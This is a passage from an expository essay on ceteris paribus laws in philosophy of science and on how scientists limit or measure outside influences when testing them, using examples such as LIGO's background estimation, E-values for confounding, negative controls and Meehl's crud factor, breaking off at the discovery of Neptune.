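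### Invariance: what happens when someone changes the cause

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock focus on suppositions that an experimenter could make true, at least in principle. An intervention on a variable X cuts X off from its usual causes and changes other variables only through X. They call a relation Y = f(X) invariant if it would hold for at least two values of X set by intervention.

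In a sealed rigid container, the pressure of a gas is proportional to its absolute temperature. If an experimenter heats the gas from 30 °C to 40 °C, the pressure should rise by about 3.3 per cent. If it does, the relation is invariant over at least that range. By contrast, every golden sphere is less than a mile across, but no intervention would show that a sphere's size depends on its being gold.

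Invariance comes in degrees. An equation relating a plant's growth to water and fertiliser may work for moderate amounts but fail when the soil is flooded. On this reading, the flooded plant shows where the equation stops holding but doesn't refute it within its range. The equation would fail completely if changing the water never changed growth in the way it describes.

Woodward also distinguishes the variables in a generalisation from background conditions. For example, economists often assume that people choose what best serves their interests. They want this assumption to hold when prices, incentives or information change. They know that some drugs and brain operations could make a selfish person generous, but they ignore such cases as long as they are rare.

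Lange objects that the minimum requirement is too weak. A relation that holds for only two values of X, under very unusual background conditions, would satisfy it, and he doubts that such a relation can explain much. Woodward and Hitchcock can reply that a relation with a wider range explains more, so meeting the minimum is only a start. Woodward also denies that sciences outside fundamental physics need laws. In their *Editorial* to a journal issue on the subject, Earman, Glymour and Mitchell (2002) report his view that these sciences need causal generalisations that researchers can test rigorously, most of which are not laws. A tester who accepts this view should state the range over which she varied the cause, because saying only that the relation is invariant conveys very little.

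### Dispositions: what each system contributes

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1836 that laws have no exceptions. On his view, the law of falling is that all heavy bodies *tend* to fall to the ground. A rising balloon is therefore not an exception, because it also tends to fall, but the air pushes it up more strongly. Both influences act in every case, and together they determine what happens.

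The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright developed this idea in the 1980s. She argued that a factor carries its capacity from one situation to another, which is why scientists can use experiments under ideal conditions to explain events under messy ones. In *Where do laws of nature come from?*, she describes regular patterns as the product of a "nomological machine", a fixed enough arrangement of parts that keeps operating successfully. Without such an arrangement, the capacities remain but the pattern may disappear.

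Hüttemann removes the exception clause by replacing "other things being equal, As behave in way B" with "all As are disposed to behave in way B". A disposition can be present without showing fully, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The disposition in a physical law shows fully when the system is isolated.

One of his examples is the carbon monoxide molecule, which consists of one carbon atom and one oxygen atom. The molecule can spin, and the distance between its atoms can oscillate. Physicists describe these motions as two systems, a rotator and an oscillator, although neither is a separate piece of the molecule. Each has its own expression for energy:

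H_rot = L² / 2I

H_osc = P² / 2μ + μω²Q² / 2

In the first expression, L is the angular momentum and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change the spin. In the second, P and Q are the momentum and position of the oscillation, ω is its frequency, and μ is a mass calculated from the masses of the two atoms. A composition law is a rule for working out how a whole behaves from the contributions of its parts. The composition law of quantum mechanics gives the physicist the possible states of the combined system and allows her to add the energies:

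H = H_rot + H_osc

From this she can calculate the energies that the molecule may have:

E = ħ²l(l + 1) / 2I + ħω(n + ½)

Here l and n are whole numbers starting from zero, and ħ is a constant of nature. Even at n = 0 the oscillator contributes ½ħω, so the molecule never has the energy of the rotator alone. A physicist can still test the law for the rotator by calculating the differences between the combined energies and comparing them with the energies of the photons the molecule absorbs. If they don't match, at least one of the two laws is wrong, or the motions affect each other in a way that she left out.

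In a crystal, neighbouring ions affect each other, so physicists add a term for each pair of neighbours to the energies of the separate ions. The full explanation therefore needs laws for the parts in isolation, laws for their interactions and a law of composition.

Earman and Roberts object that dispositions do not explain what happens. Knowing that a magnet tends to attract steel isn't enough to predict whether a nearby paper clip will move, because something else may hold it in place. Cartwright claims that real situations always contain influences that no scientific theory covers. Earman and Roberts reply that any outcome would then be compatible with any set of capacities, since a defender could blame every failure on such an influence. Hüttemann answers that composition laws solve the problem in fundamental physics, because they specify exactly how much each disposition contributes.

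This answer is much less useful in other sciences, where composition laws are scarce and researchers have rules of thumb at best. An earthquake, a rumour and a tax can all affect the price of bread, but economics has no quantity like total force that combines their effects. Where causes interact, as they do in organisms and neural networks, a rule for combining two of them may fail once a third is present. Some influences also lie outside a science's subject, so a composition law stated in purely economic terms could not include an earthquake.

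Another objection, from Lipton, is that specifying when a disposition shows itself brings back the problem of exception clauses. If it shows itself "when nothing interferes", the law again risks being empty. Hüttemann replies that the condition is isolation, meaning that no other factors are present, whether or not they would interfere. This condition is definite, but no real system meets it, so a tester can only approach it, for example by weakening a magnetic field step by step.

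### Normality: what usually happens, or what people expect

Gerhard Schurz reads "birds can fly" as "birds normally can fly", and takes this to imply that most birds can fly, so the law can be tested by counting. If most birds turned out to be flightless, the law would be false, even if biologists could explain every case. This reading avoids a strange result. If "other things being equal" meant "when nothing interferes", then "other things being equal, there are no clouds in the sky" could be true in a place where it is always cloudy.

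Schurz gives a reason to expect such majorities in the sciences of living things. Organisms must stay within certain states to survive, and natural selection has favoured those that do this well, so they are usually in these states. He extends the argument to the products of cultural evolution, such as governments, which normally try to keep their economies intact. Physics is different, because astronomers arrive at a perfectly elliptical orbit by leaving out most of what affects a planet, whereas a normal bird exists and its complicated build lets it fly.

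Reasoning with such laws also differs from ordinary deduction. Someone who learns that an animal is a bird may conclude that it can fly, but should withdraw the conclusion on learning that its wings are broken, without having to give up the law. The logic of high probabilities can be used to identify which conclusions are safe. It defines the uncertainty of "As are normally Bs" as one minus the probability that an A is a B, and in a valid inference the uncertainty of the conclusion never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If 5 per cent of the birds in a region cannot fly and 1 per cent have lost their feathers, then at most 6 per cent of those with feathers cannot fly. No such limit applies to birds with broken wings, because they may all belong to the 5 per cent.

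Some philosophers of biology and cognitive scientists deny that "normally" implies "most". For example, the statement "sperm fertilise eggs" is true, though very few sperm do. Strevens (2012) uses this example in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, in a discussion of when to say "all" or "some". Schurz's argument from survival doesn't remove the difficulty, because a species can survive even if nearly every sperm fails. The argument is stronger for things an organism must do constantly to stay alive, such as keeping its temperature within limits.

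Wolfgang Spohn explains normality in terms of belief. He ranks possible situations by how exceptional a person considers them. Rank 0 contains situations with nothing out of the ordinary, rank 1 contains exceptions, and rank 2 contains exceptions to those exceptions. Believing a law with an exception clause means believing that it holds in every rank 0 situation.

His example is Hooke's law, F = kx, by which the force on a spring is proportional to how far it stretches. The law fails if the spring is overstretched, or if its metal is uneven or warmer in some places than others. A shopkeeper with a spring balance can rely on the law without listing these conditions, because well-made springs in ordinary use meet them. She can test it by hanging a weight on an ordinary spring and then adding an equal one, which should double the stretch. A different result counts against the law unless she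 finds something abnormal about the spring.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Spohn has not turned the law into one without exceptions, "if conditions are normal, F = kx", because there may be no way to state the normal conditions without repeating that the law holds. For example, a caesium-137 atom normally decays within 60 years, but whether a particular atom does so is a matter of chance, so no description of normal conditions could guarantee it. Testers still face a difficulty, because two people with different expectations can disagree about whether a failed test took place under normal conditions.

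### Mechanisms that scientists do not fully know

On Strevens's account, a scientist can refer to the right conditions without knowing what they are. Strevens takes a causal generalisation to be about one particular mechanism, which he calls its target. "Other things being equal, Fs are G" means:

When conditions O hold, F brings about G by way of mechanism M.

O includes everything that M needs to operate and the absence of anything that would interfere with M or undo its effect. Scientists can refer to O even if they know only part of it, just as people could talk about gold before anyone knew what distinguishes it chemically from other metals.

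Strevens imagines biologists who believe that ravens are black, then find a group of grey ones and conclude that the generalisation is false. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the development of black feathers. Strevens argues that they would then regard the grey ravens as irrelevant all along, like ravens that someone had bleached. The biologists had meant to describe the natural colouring mechanism, even though they could not have listed the pollutant as an exception.

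Astronomy provides a more realistic case. Henrietta Leavitt found that certain stars that brighten and dim regularly, now called Cepheids, obey a relation between brightness and period. In one version it is

M = −2.81 log P − 1.43

where P is the period in days and M is the absolute magnitude, a measure of brightness on which lower numbers are brighter. A star with a period of 10 days should have a magnitude of −4.24, and one with a period of 100 days should have a magnitude of −7.05. Leavitt did not know why the stars varied. According to Strevens, she intended the relation to cover whatever stars varied by the same mechanism as those she had studied. Astronomers later found similar-looking stars that did not fit and, once they understood the causes, placed some of them in a separate class.

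This could make a generalisation too easy to defend, because there may nearly always be some mechanism that would make it true. In the decades after the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation meant lower unemployment. In the 1970s both rose. A defender could claim that the generalisation was still true, because one mechanism does produce this relation if people's expectations about inflation stay the same. Strevens replies that economists had meant to describe the mechanisms at work in Western economies, where expectations did change, and the generalisation was false of those mechanisms.

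The account also needs a standard for when two cases involve the same mechanism. Strevens says they do if they have the same causal explanation. Scientists can still fail to pick out a single mechanism. For example, "diabetes causes high blood sugar" covers two, because in type 1 diabetes the body cannot produce insulin, while in type 2 its cells do not respond to it properly. Victorian doctors who attributed insomnia to "hysteria" picked out no mechanism, and Strevens considers such a claim defective rather than false.

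A tester who adopts this reading may not know the result of a test for a long time. When the imaginary biologists find the grey ravens, they can't tell whether they have a counterexample until they find out what made the feathers grey. A defender who never looks for the cause could defend any generalisation indefinitely, so this reading needs independent evidence of interference as much as any other does.

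### Rejecting such laws

Earman and Roberts think that the search for the meaning of these laws is a mistake. They first give the best definition they can. A generalisation is a ceteris paribus law of a science if it meets three conditions:

1. Nobody can systematically produce violations with the techniques of that science.
2. There are conditions under which it is at least approximately true.
3. These conditions hold in most of its intended applications.

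The laws of thermodynamics meet this definition. According to the second law, the entropy of a closed system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. Under a microscope, small violations are visible in the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, but nobody has built a machine that exploits them. Physicists can also calculate how rare larger violations are, so "most" has a precise meaning. But they do not attach "ceteris paribus" to these laws. Economists and psychologists do use such clauses, but cannot say precisely what "most of the intended applications" means. Earman and Roberts conclude that the clause marks a theory as unfinished. Scientists cannot yet confirm or refute the generalisation, and they need to improve the theory until it makes a definite claim.

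They do not conclude that the social sciences are unscientific. They think that researchers in these fields often test a different kind of claim:

In population H, P is positively correlated with S in every group whose members do not differ in the variables V₁, …, Vₙ.

Their example is Jeffery Paige's study of farming societies between 1948 and 1970. P is how politically active the cultivators were, and S describes their economic relations with non-cultivators. The controlled variables include how close progressive urban parties were. A researcher can test this claim because every variable in it is named. Earman and Roberts object only to the further inference that P and S vary together "other things being equal", which they think adds nothing definite.

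Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey argued that anyone who rejects laws with exceptions must say how economics and psychology can explain anything. Earman and Roberts answer that statistical claims can explain without being laws. Paige's results can help explain why cultivators in one community were politically active, and may reveal some of the causes, even if no law covers all such communities.

Cartwright replied in 2002 that scientists test laws with exception clauses just as they test other laws. In her view, the clause makes explicit a requirement of every good experimental design, to control for all interference, including kinds that no known theory describes. She also argued that critics have too narrow a view of the concepts that successful sciences use, and that they overestimate how widely even the best laws without such clauses apply. Earman, Glymour and Mitchell note that her main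 aim is to show that laws are about capacities, and that earlier readers had misunderstood her as defending vague laws.

Randomised experiments support part of Cartwright's reply, because they can balance influences that nobody has identified. But such an experiment gives strong evidence only about the population from which the researchers drew their sample. Earman and Roberts can accept the result as a statistical claim about that population, but they still disagree with Cartwright about applying it elsewhere. If the experiment has revealed a stable capacity, researchers have reason to expect that capacity to contribute in other populations too. Someone who accepts only the statistical claim needs new evidence for each population.

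### The law of demand under each reading

In this debate, the law of demand is the claim that the price of a good rises when demand for it rises and supply stays the same. (Economists also use the name for the claim that people buy more of a good when its price falls.) Suppose that an economist records 100 towns in which demand for bread rose over a year while supply did not change. The price rose in 80 of them. Of the other 20 towns, 12 had a legal price cap, 5 had suffered an earthquake, and 3 had no known disturbance. The readings treat these exceptions differently:

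| Reading | The 17 towns with a cap or an earthquake | The 3 unexplained towns |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The exception clause covers them | Negligible, if being right in 80 of 83 towns is good enough |
| Invariance | They may lie outside the range in which the relation holds | They may reveal a further limit |
| Disposition | Demand pushed the price up, but something else cancelled the push | Another influence is missing from the account, or the law is false |
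| High probability | They count as exceptions, but 80 out of 100 is still most | They count in the same way |
| Ranked belief | Conditions were abnormal, so they do not count | They count against the law unless the economist finds something abnormal |
| Target mechanism | Irrelevant, if the cap or earthquake blocked the mechanism | Undecided until someone finds the cause |
| Statistical claim only | They belong in separate groups | They weaken the correlation among towns without caps or earthquakes |

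If price caps had kept the price from rising in 80 of the 100 towns, the law would be false on Schurz's reading, because most of the prices would not have risen. It could still be true on the disposition and mechanism readings.

The 80 towns where the price rose do not settle the matter either. Wages may have gone up there, leading people to buy more bread and also raising bakers' costs. The economist would then have no evidence of invariance, because nothing had changed demand without also changing costs. She could get some by giving bread vouchers to people in randomly chosen towns and comparing prices there with prices elsewhere. On Strevens's reading, she would also have to check whether the price rose through the mechanism she had in mind, in which sellers notice the extra demand and charge more. A town where the price rose only because of bakers' costs would not support her claim.

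To test for a disposition, she could track a price as a government raises the cap on it in small steps. If the price rises with the cap until the cap no longer limits it, this suggests that demand was pushing the price up even while the cap held it down.

To test the statistical claim, she needs towns where demand did not rise. Suppose she finds 100 of these, with the same supply and no caps or earthquakes, and the price rose in 30 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent of the 83 undisturbed towns where demand rose. Earman and Roberts would accept this as a definite result about those towns in that year.

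## Removing, balancing and bounding outside influences

However the economist interprets the law of demand, an earthquake or a price cap can spoil her test, so she has to deal with outside factors before she looks at any prices. It is best to remove a factor, but if she can't, she can try to balance it between two groups of towns. If she can't run an experiment at all, she may still be able to measure how often outside factors produce the predicted result by chance, or calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain that result.

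### Shielding

Hempel's physicist can close the windows to keep out draughts and hang her magnets inside an iron-alloy box, which diverts most outside magnetic fields.

Physicists have taken shielding much further at LIGO, a pair of detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, that search for gravitational waves. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, two black holes that spiral into each other send out waves that stretch and squeeze space. Each detector uses laser light to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms set at right angles. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016, for the LIGO and Virgo collaborations) reported the first direct detection of these waves, on 14 September 2015. At its peak, the wave changed the difference between the arms' lengths by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly 1/400 of the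 width of a proton.

Footsteps near the detector move the ground far more than the signal moves the mirrors. The mirrors therefore hang from four-stage pendulums on platforms that counteract vibration. Above 10 hertz, this reduces the ground motion that reaches the mirrors by a factor of more than ten billion. The light travels through a vacuum, and staff stay out of the optics rooms while the detector is recording.

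The physicists also checked how much outside disturbance still affected the detectors. They produced magnetic fields, radio signals, sounds and vibrations near the detectors, and compared the detectors' response with that of nearby sensors. The sensors were more sensitive, so they would have clearly recorded any outside disturbance strong enough to imitate the wave. The physicists calculated from the sensor readings that disturbances during the second when the signal arrived could account for at most 6 per cent of its strength.

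A tester can only shield against, or install sensors for, the kinds of disturbance she has thought of. *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) describes brief glitches called blip transients, which cover much the same frequencies as the wave from two merging black holes. Each detector has more than 200,000 channels that monitor the instrument and its surroundings, but at the time none had revealed a cause.

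### Randomisation and the side effects of a treatment

Randomisation can deal with factors that nobody has thought of. Suppose researchers compare a new method of teaching fractions with the old one by drawing lots to decide which 100 of 200 pupils will learn by the new method. Half of the pupils have private tutors, but the researchers don't know this. The share of tutored pupils in the two groups will typically differ by about 7 percentage points. With 20,000 pupils, the typical difference would be 0.7 points. The same reasoning applies to sleep, eyesight and everything else that was true of the pupils before the draw, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference in test scores such imbalances are likely to cause.

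Random assignment does not balance anything that the treatment itself brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new teaching method that improves results only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Every pupil in one group benefits from the extra motivation and nobody in the other group does, so adding more pupils doesn't help. The researchers could give the second group a different new method, or wait a few years until the first is no longer new. Drug trials similarly give the comparison group a dummy pill. But all these remedies depend on someone suspecting such an effect of the treatment.

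A side effect can also differ from person to person. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Paul Meehl (1990) imagined a test of how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. To make students anxious, the experimenter falsely tells some of them that they failed an exam. A strong student may not believe it, or may be angry at the grader. A weak student may have expected to fail. The experimenter wants to change only anxiety, but she also makes some students angry, which may reduce their wish for company. Even if she chooses at random who receives the false news, she can't attribute the result to anxiety alone.

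### Counting chance coincidences at LIGO

The LIGO physicists cannot randomize when black holes collide. They also cannot shield their detectors to see what they record when no gravitational wave is passing, because nothing blocks such waves. They therefore needed another way to measure how often glitches alone would look like a detection.

The search for gravitational waves relies on two detectors. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and takes at most 10 milliseconds to pass between them. The search therefore looks for matching signals that reach both sites within 15 milliseconds of each other, which allows 5 milliseconds for timing errors. A glitch at one site can pass this test only if another occurs at the other site at nearly the same moment.

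To count such accidents, the physicists shift one detector's record in time, for example by 0.1 seconds, and search the pair of records again. No wave could have caused a match between signals that were really a tenth of a second apart, so any match must be a coincidence. They then shift the record by another 0.1 seconds and repeat the search. *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (2015) gives the total amount of artificial data as

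T_b = T² / δ

where T is the length of the real record and δ is the size of each shift. For the first detection, the physicists had 16 days of data from both detectors, or about 1.4 million seconds. With shifts of 0.1 seconds this gives about 1.9 × 10¹³ seconds, or roughly 600,000 years. The exact figure in the published search was 608,000 years.

In all that time, no coincidence was as strong as the real signal. The physicists had sorted possible signals into three classes, so noise had three chances to produce a strong one, and they divided the period by three to account for this. They concluded that noise would produce such a strong signal less than once in 203,000 years. The probability of it doing so during the 16 days was less than 2 in 10 million. Noise would produce a signal like the second strongest candidate once every 2.3 years. With about three times as much data, *Binary Black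 Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) lowered the limit for the first detection to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or less than once in 1.7 million years.

Hempel objected to probabilistic predictions because no theory includes the frequency of outside disturbances. General relativity doesn't include the frequency of glitches at LIGO either, but the physicists measured it. Hempel also pointed out that a frequency measured on one occasion may not hold on the next. The physicists reduced this risk by using data from the 16 days around the detection and leaving the detectors' settings unchanged until they had enough data. Their method, which recombines the glitches recorded in that time, counts blip transients correctly even though nobody can explain them. But it can't include a kind of glitch that didn't occur during those 16 days.

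It also assumes that glitches at the two sites are independent. If lightning disturbed both detectors at once, shifting the records would separate the two disturbances in time, and the physicists would underestimate how often noise looks like a wave. To rule out shared causes, they had to use sensors and physical calculations. Abbott and colleagues report that the magnetic fields lightning sets up around the whole Earth are too weak to matter, and that background radio signals were at least a hundred times too weak. Showers of particles from cosmic rays extend only about 10 kilometres, so one shower could not reach both sites. The false-alarm rate accounts for unknown causes that act on one site, but the physicists could rule out only the shared causes they had listed.

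### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Epidemiologists who study smoking can't assign people to smoke for decades, so they compare smokers with non-smokers. The two groups may also differ in other ways. A factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a confounder.

As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found in 1950 that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer, after adjusting for many other differences. In 1957 the statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a hidden gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Nobody could rule out such a gene, but in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong its effects would have to be to explain the association.

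Suppose that smoking has no effect and that the gene multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by b. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the gene and p₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. The risk ratio, which is the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk, is then

RR = (1 + p₁(b − 1)) / (1 + p₀(b − 1))

However large b is, this ratio stays below p₁/p₀, so to produce a risk ratio of nine, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10 per cent of non-smokers had it, more than 90 per cent of smokers would need it. If 12 per cent of non-smokers had it, it could not explain the association, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need it. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) reports that Cornfield and colleagues concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested". They also had other evidence, including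 experiments on animals.

The gene would have to raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold too, since the ratio cannot exceed b either. Even a gene that met both conditions exactly would fall well short. Let a stand for p₁/p₀, the number of times more common the gene is among smokers. For given values of a and b, the gene creates the largest false association if every smoker has it. Then p₁ is 1, p₀ is 1/a, and the formula becomes

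B = ab / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 9, B is 81/17, or about 4.8. The gene could account for a risk ratio of at most 4.8, leaving a true ratio of at least 9/4.8, or about 1.9. Cornfield's argument assumed a single factor that a person either has or lacks. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that B is the upper limit for any number and kind of hidden factors, if a and b stand for their largest effects. The proof also holds if the factors affect smokers more strongly than non-smokers.

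VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, used this result to define the E-value. It is the smallest number x for which a hidden factor could explain the whole association if a and b were both equal to x. Setting B equal to the observed risk ratio gives x² / (2x − 1) = RR, and solving for x gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. For the smokers' risk ratio of 9, it is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. If either a or b is smaller than the E-value, the other must be larger. For example, a gene that was ten times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 81. (For a risk ratio below 1, one takes its inverse first, so 0.5 has the same E-value as 2.)

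VanderWeele and Ding compared two findings about breastfeeding. In one study, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as breastfed infants, which gives an E-value of about 7.3. Mothers who smoke may be less likely to breastfeed, and smoke can damage an infant's lungs. Even if smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and quadrupled the risk of death, B would be 1.6, and a risk ratio of about 2.4 would remain. In the other study, breastfed children had 0.8 times the risk of leukaemia, which gives an E-value of 1.8. The association with leukaemia was very unlikely to be due to chance, but a fairly weak hidden factor could explain it.

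### Objections to the E-value

The E-value is easy to calculate, and some researchers now report it routinely. Researchers on the Global Flourishing Study, for example, calculate one for every association between an earlier exposure and a later outcome (*Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*).

John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum objected in 2019 that the E-value adds no information to the risk ratio, because it is calculated from the risk ratio alone. For all but the smallest risk ratios, it is close to 2 × RR − 0.5. They also argued that no general rule can determine which E-values are large. Two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for income, education and smoking and the other adjusted for nothing. VanderWeele and Ding agree that the E-value needs context, and would trust the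 study with more adjustments. They still think it is useful because readers can compare the strength of confounding needed to explain away a result with the strength of known factors.

The formula's worst case may also be unrealistic, because it requires every exposed person to have the hidden factor. A rare factor would create less bias, so in this respect the E-value makes an association look weaker than it is. Several confounders together can have the opposite effect. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, grant that their combined influence could be so large that even a high E-value would provide little evidence of causation. The E-value also doesn't account for other errors, such as faulty measurements or missing data.

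How researchers use E-values is a further problem. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis examined 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific unmeasured confounder, and 33 gave an E-value for the main estimate but not for the end of its confidence interval nearest to no effect. VanderWeele and Mathur consider both figures unsatisfactory, and think researchers probably report E-values more often when they are large. But they point out that 52 of 69 comparison articles without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

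Researchers also interpret E-values differently. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia* describes a result with an E-value of 1.73 as moderately robust, although VanderWeele and Ding had treated 1.8 as a sign of weak evidence in the leukaemia study. Different subjects may justify different standards, but a researcher has to show that confounders strong enough to explain away her result are unlikely in her subject, for example by reporting how strongly the factors she measured affect the outcome.

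### Negative controls

An E-value shows how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the result, but not whether such a factor exists. A negative control can provide evidence that one does. It is a comparison in which the supposed cause should make no difference but the suspected hidden factor would. If a difference appears, something other than the supposed cause must be responsible.

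Many studies found that older people who had a flu vaccination were much less likely to die in winter than those who had not. But very ill people may be less likely to get vaccinated. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference by looking at deaths before the flu season, when the vaccine could not have prevented deaths from flu. Vaccinated people were 61 per cent less likely to die before the flu season and 44 per cent less likely during it. The difference was largest when the vaccine could not have caused it, so the two groups must have differed in health from the start.

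The control shows that the original comparison is unreliable, but not that the vaccine was useless. Researchers cannot simply subtract one percentage from the other, because the initial difference in health may shrink over the winter as some of the frailest people die. They need better data on health to find out how well the vaccine works.

A negative control that shows no difference is reassuring only if the hidden factor would have affected it. Deaths from lightning would be a poor control for the vaccine, because frail people are hardly more likely to be struck. LIGO's shifted records have the same weakness. No gravitational wave could have caused the matches in them, so they serve as a negative control for glitches that occur independently at the two sites, but they can't reveal a disturbance that reaches both sites together.

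### Why a success may show little

In psychology and sociology, outside factors that might imitate a predicted effect are so common that almost any prediction of a relation between two variables has a fair chance of success. Meehl called this the crud factor. He wrote that in these fields "everything correlates to some extent with everything else", because people's traits have many causes in their genes and life histories, and these causes are related.

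He and his colleague David Lykken had seen this in a survey of 57,000 high-school students in Minnesota in 1966. The questionnaire covered topics such as family background, religion, hobbies and career plans. They examined 15 variables, which form 105 pairs, and found a statistically significant relation in every pair. (A relation is statistically significant if one that strong would rarely appear in a sample when the variables are unrelated.) When they counted each hobby and school club separately, they had 45 variables, and 92 per cent of the 990 pairs were significantly related. For example, 83 per cent of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68 per cent of Lutherans, and Methodists were nearly twice as likely as Baptists to plan to become conservationists.

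These differences are real and presumably have explanations. The difficulty is that a researcher could have "predicted" many of them from a theory that had nothing to do with them. To estimate how often this would work, Meehl imagined psychologists who draw a theory from one pot and a pair of variables from another, then choose at random whether to predict a positive or a negative correlation. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. His calculation went as follows:

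1. Suppose that the typical correlation between two variables is 0.30.
2. Split people into those above and those below the middle on one variable. The groups then differ by 1.6 standard deviations on that variable, and by 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations on the other.
3. With 37 people in each group, which Meehl found to be typical, a difference of this size is statistically significant about 64 per cent of the time.
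4. The random choice of direction is right half of the time, so the prediction succeeds in about 32 per cent of tests.

A worthless theory would therefore pass about one test in three, rather than the one in twenty that the usual standard of significance implies. Meehl thought the real figure was even higher, because psychologists do not choose the direction of their predictions at random. They know, for example, that good grades tend to go with other good grades, and can guess the direction without the theory.

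The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.30. Meehl admitted that nobody knew the average correlation accurately. He noted that scales from one widely used personality test typically correlate at 0.35 to 0.40, but these scales share a format and may correlate more strongly than variables from different sources. In 2021 Christopher Ferguson and Moritz Heene tried to find a lower limit for meaningful correlations in research on aggression. Using two large surveys, they correlated delinquency and conduct problems with variables that had little theoretical connection to them. Many correlations were statistically significant, and some were about 0.10 or higher. They recommended that researchers stop treating correlations below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis. With a typical correlation of 0.10, Meehl's imaginary psychologists would succeed in about 9 per cent of tests instead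 of 32 per cent.

A single cut-off may not suit every field. In 2020 Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens found that psychologists often misunderstood the crud factor and used it to dismiss small effects they did not like. It would be better to compare a predicted correlation with the correlations between many arbitrary pairs of variables from the same data. If it is no stronger than most of those, it offers little support for the theory. The shifted records at LIGO provide the same kind of baseline for coincidences.

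Meehl exempted experiments in which researchers assign a treatment at random and study only its effect, because random assignment removes the connection between the treatment and people's existing traits. The exemption doesn't cover experiments on how the treatment's effect varies with a trait, such as introversion, because researchers don't assign the trait at random.

### Larger samples and more precise predictions

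More data would normally make a test stricter. With a prediction that specifies only a direction, the opposite can happen. Suppose that two variables have a true correlation of 0.10 for reasons that no theory under test has identified. One theory predicts only the direction of the correlation, and happens to be right half of the time. It passes if the result is statistically significant in that direction. Another theory wrongly predicts a correlation of exactly 0.30, and passes if the result does not differ significantly from 0.30. Standard formulas give these chances of passing:

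| People in the sample | Prediction of a direction, chosen at random | False prediction of exactly 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 46% |
| 400 | 32% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 47% | Almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

The random error in a measured correlation is about 1/√n, where n is the number of people, so it falls from 0.10 with 100 people to 0.01 with 10,000. The directional prediction requires only a correlation distinguishable from zero, and the crud factor ensures that the true correlation is not zero. As the error shrinks, the prediction therefore succeeds whenever its direction is right. The smaller error also makes the gap between 0.10 and 0.30 easier to detect. Meehl observed that better measurements therefore make tests harder for theories to pass in physics but easier in much of psychology.

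However, a precise prediction is a hard test only if the measurement is also precise. With only 100 people, the error is too large to separate 0.10 from 0.30 reliably, so the precise prediction is easier to pass.

The gravitational-wave detection met both requirements. The physicists used general relativity to calculate the mass and spin of the merged black hole from the early part of the signal, when the two original black holes were still spiralling inwards. They estimated the same quantities separately from the late part, and the two results agreed within the measurement error. A glitch at both sites might by chance resemble a wave, but it would be unlikely to produce this agreement as well.

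Few psychological theories can predict an exact number, but a psychologist can still make a prediction riskier by stating a minimum. Meehl gave the example of a theorist who says in advance that a correlation below 0.35 would count against his theory. If arbitrary pairs of variables in that field rarely reach 0.35, a correlation above that minimum would be hard to attribute to the crud factor.

Outside factors can also more easily make a precise prediction fail. In a sample of 100,000 people, a measured correlation of 0.29 would differ significantly from a predicted 0.30, even though a minor disturbance could easily cause that gap. A tester who makes a precise prediction should therefore state beforehand how large a deviation she will attribute to disturbances, and give independent evidence that disturbances could cause one that large.

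## Deciding what to reject when a prediction fails

A prediction may fail no matter how carefully the tester limits outside influences, and she cannot decide by logic alone whether to blame the theory, an auxiliary hypothesis or the proviso. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this choice twice with Newton's theory of gravitation and responded the same way both times, but they were right only once.

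### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was clearly off the path that astronomers had calculated from the pull of the sun and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that Newton's theory was correct and rejected the proviso that the calculation included every relevant force. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked backwards from the deviations to its position. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune within one degree of the place Le Verrier had given him.

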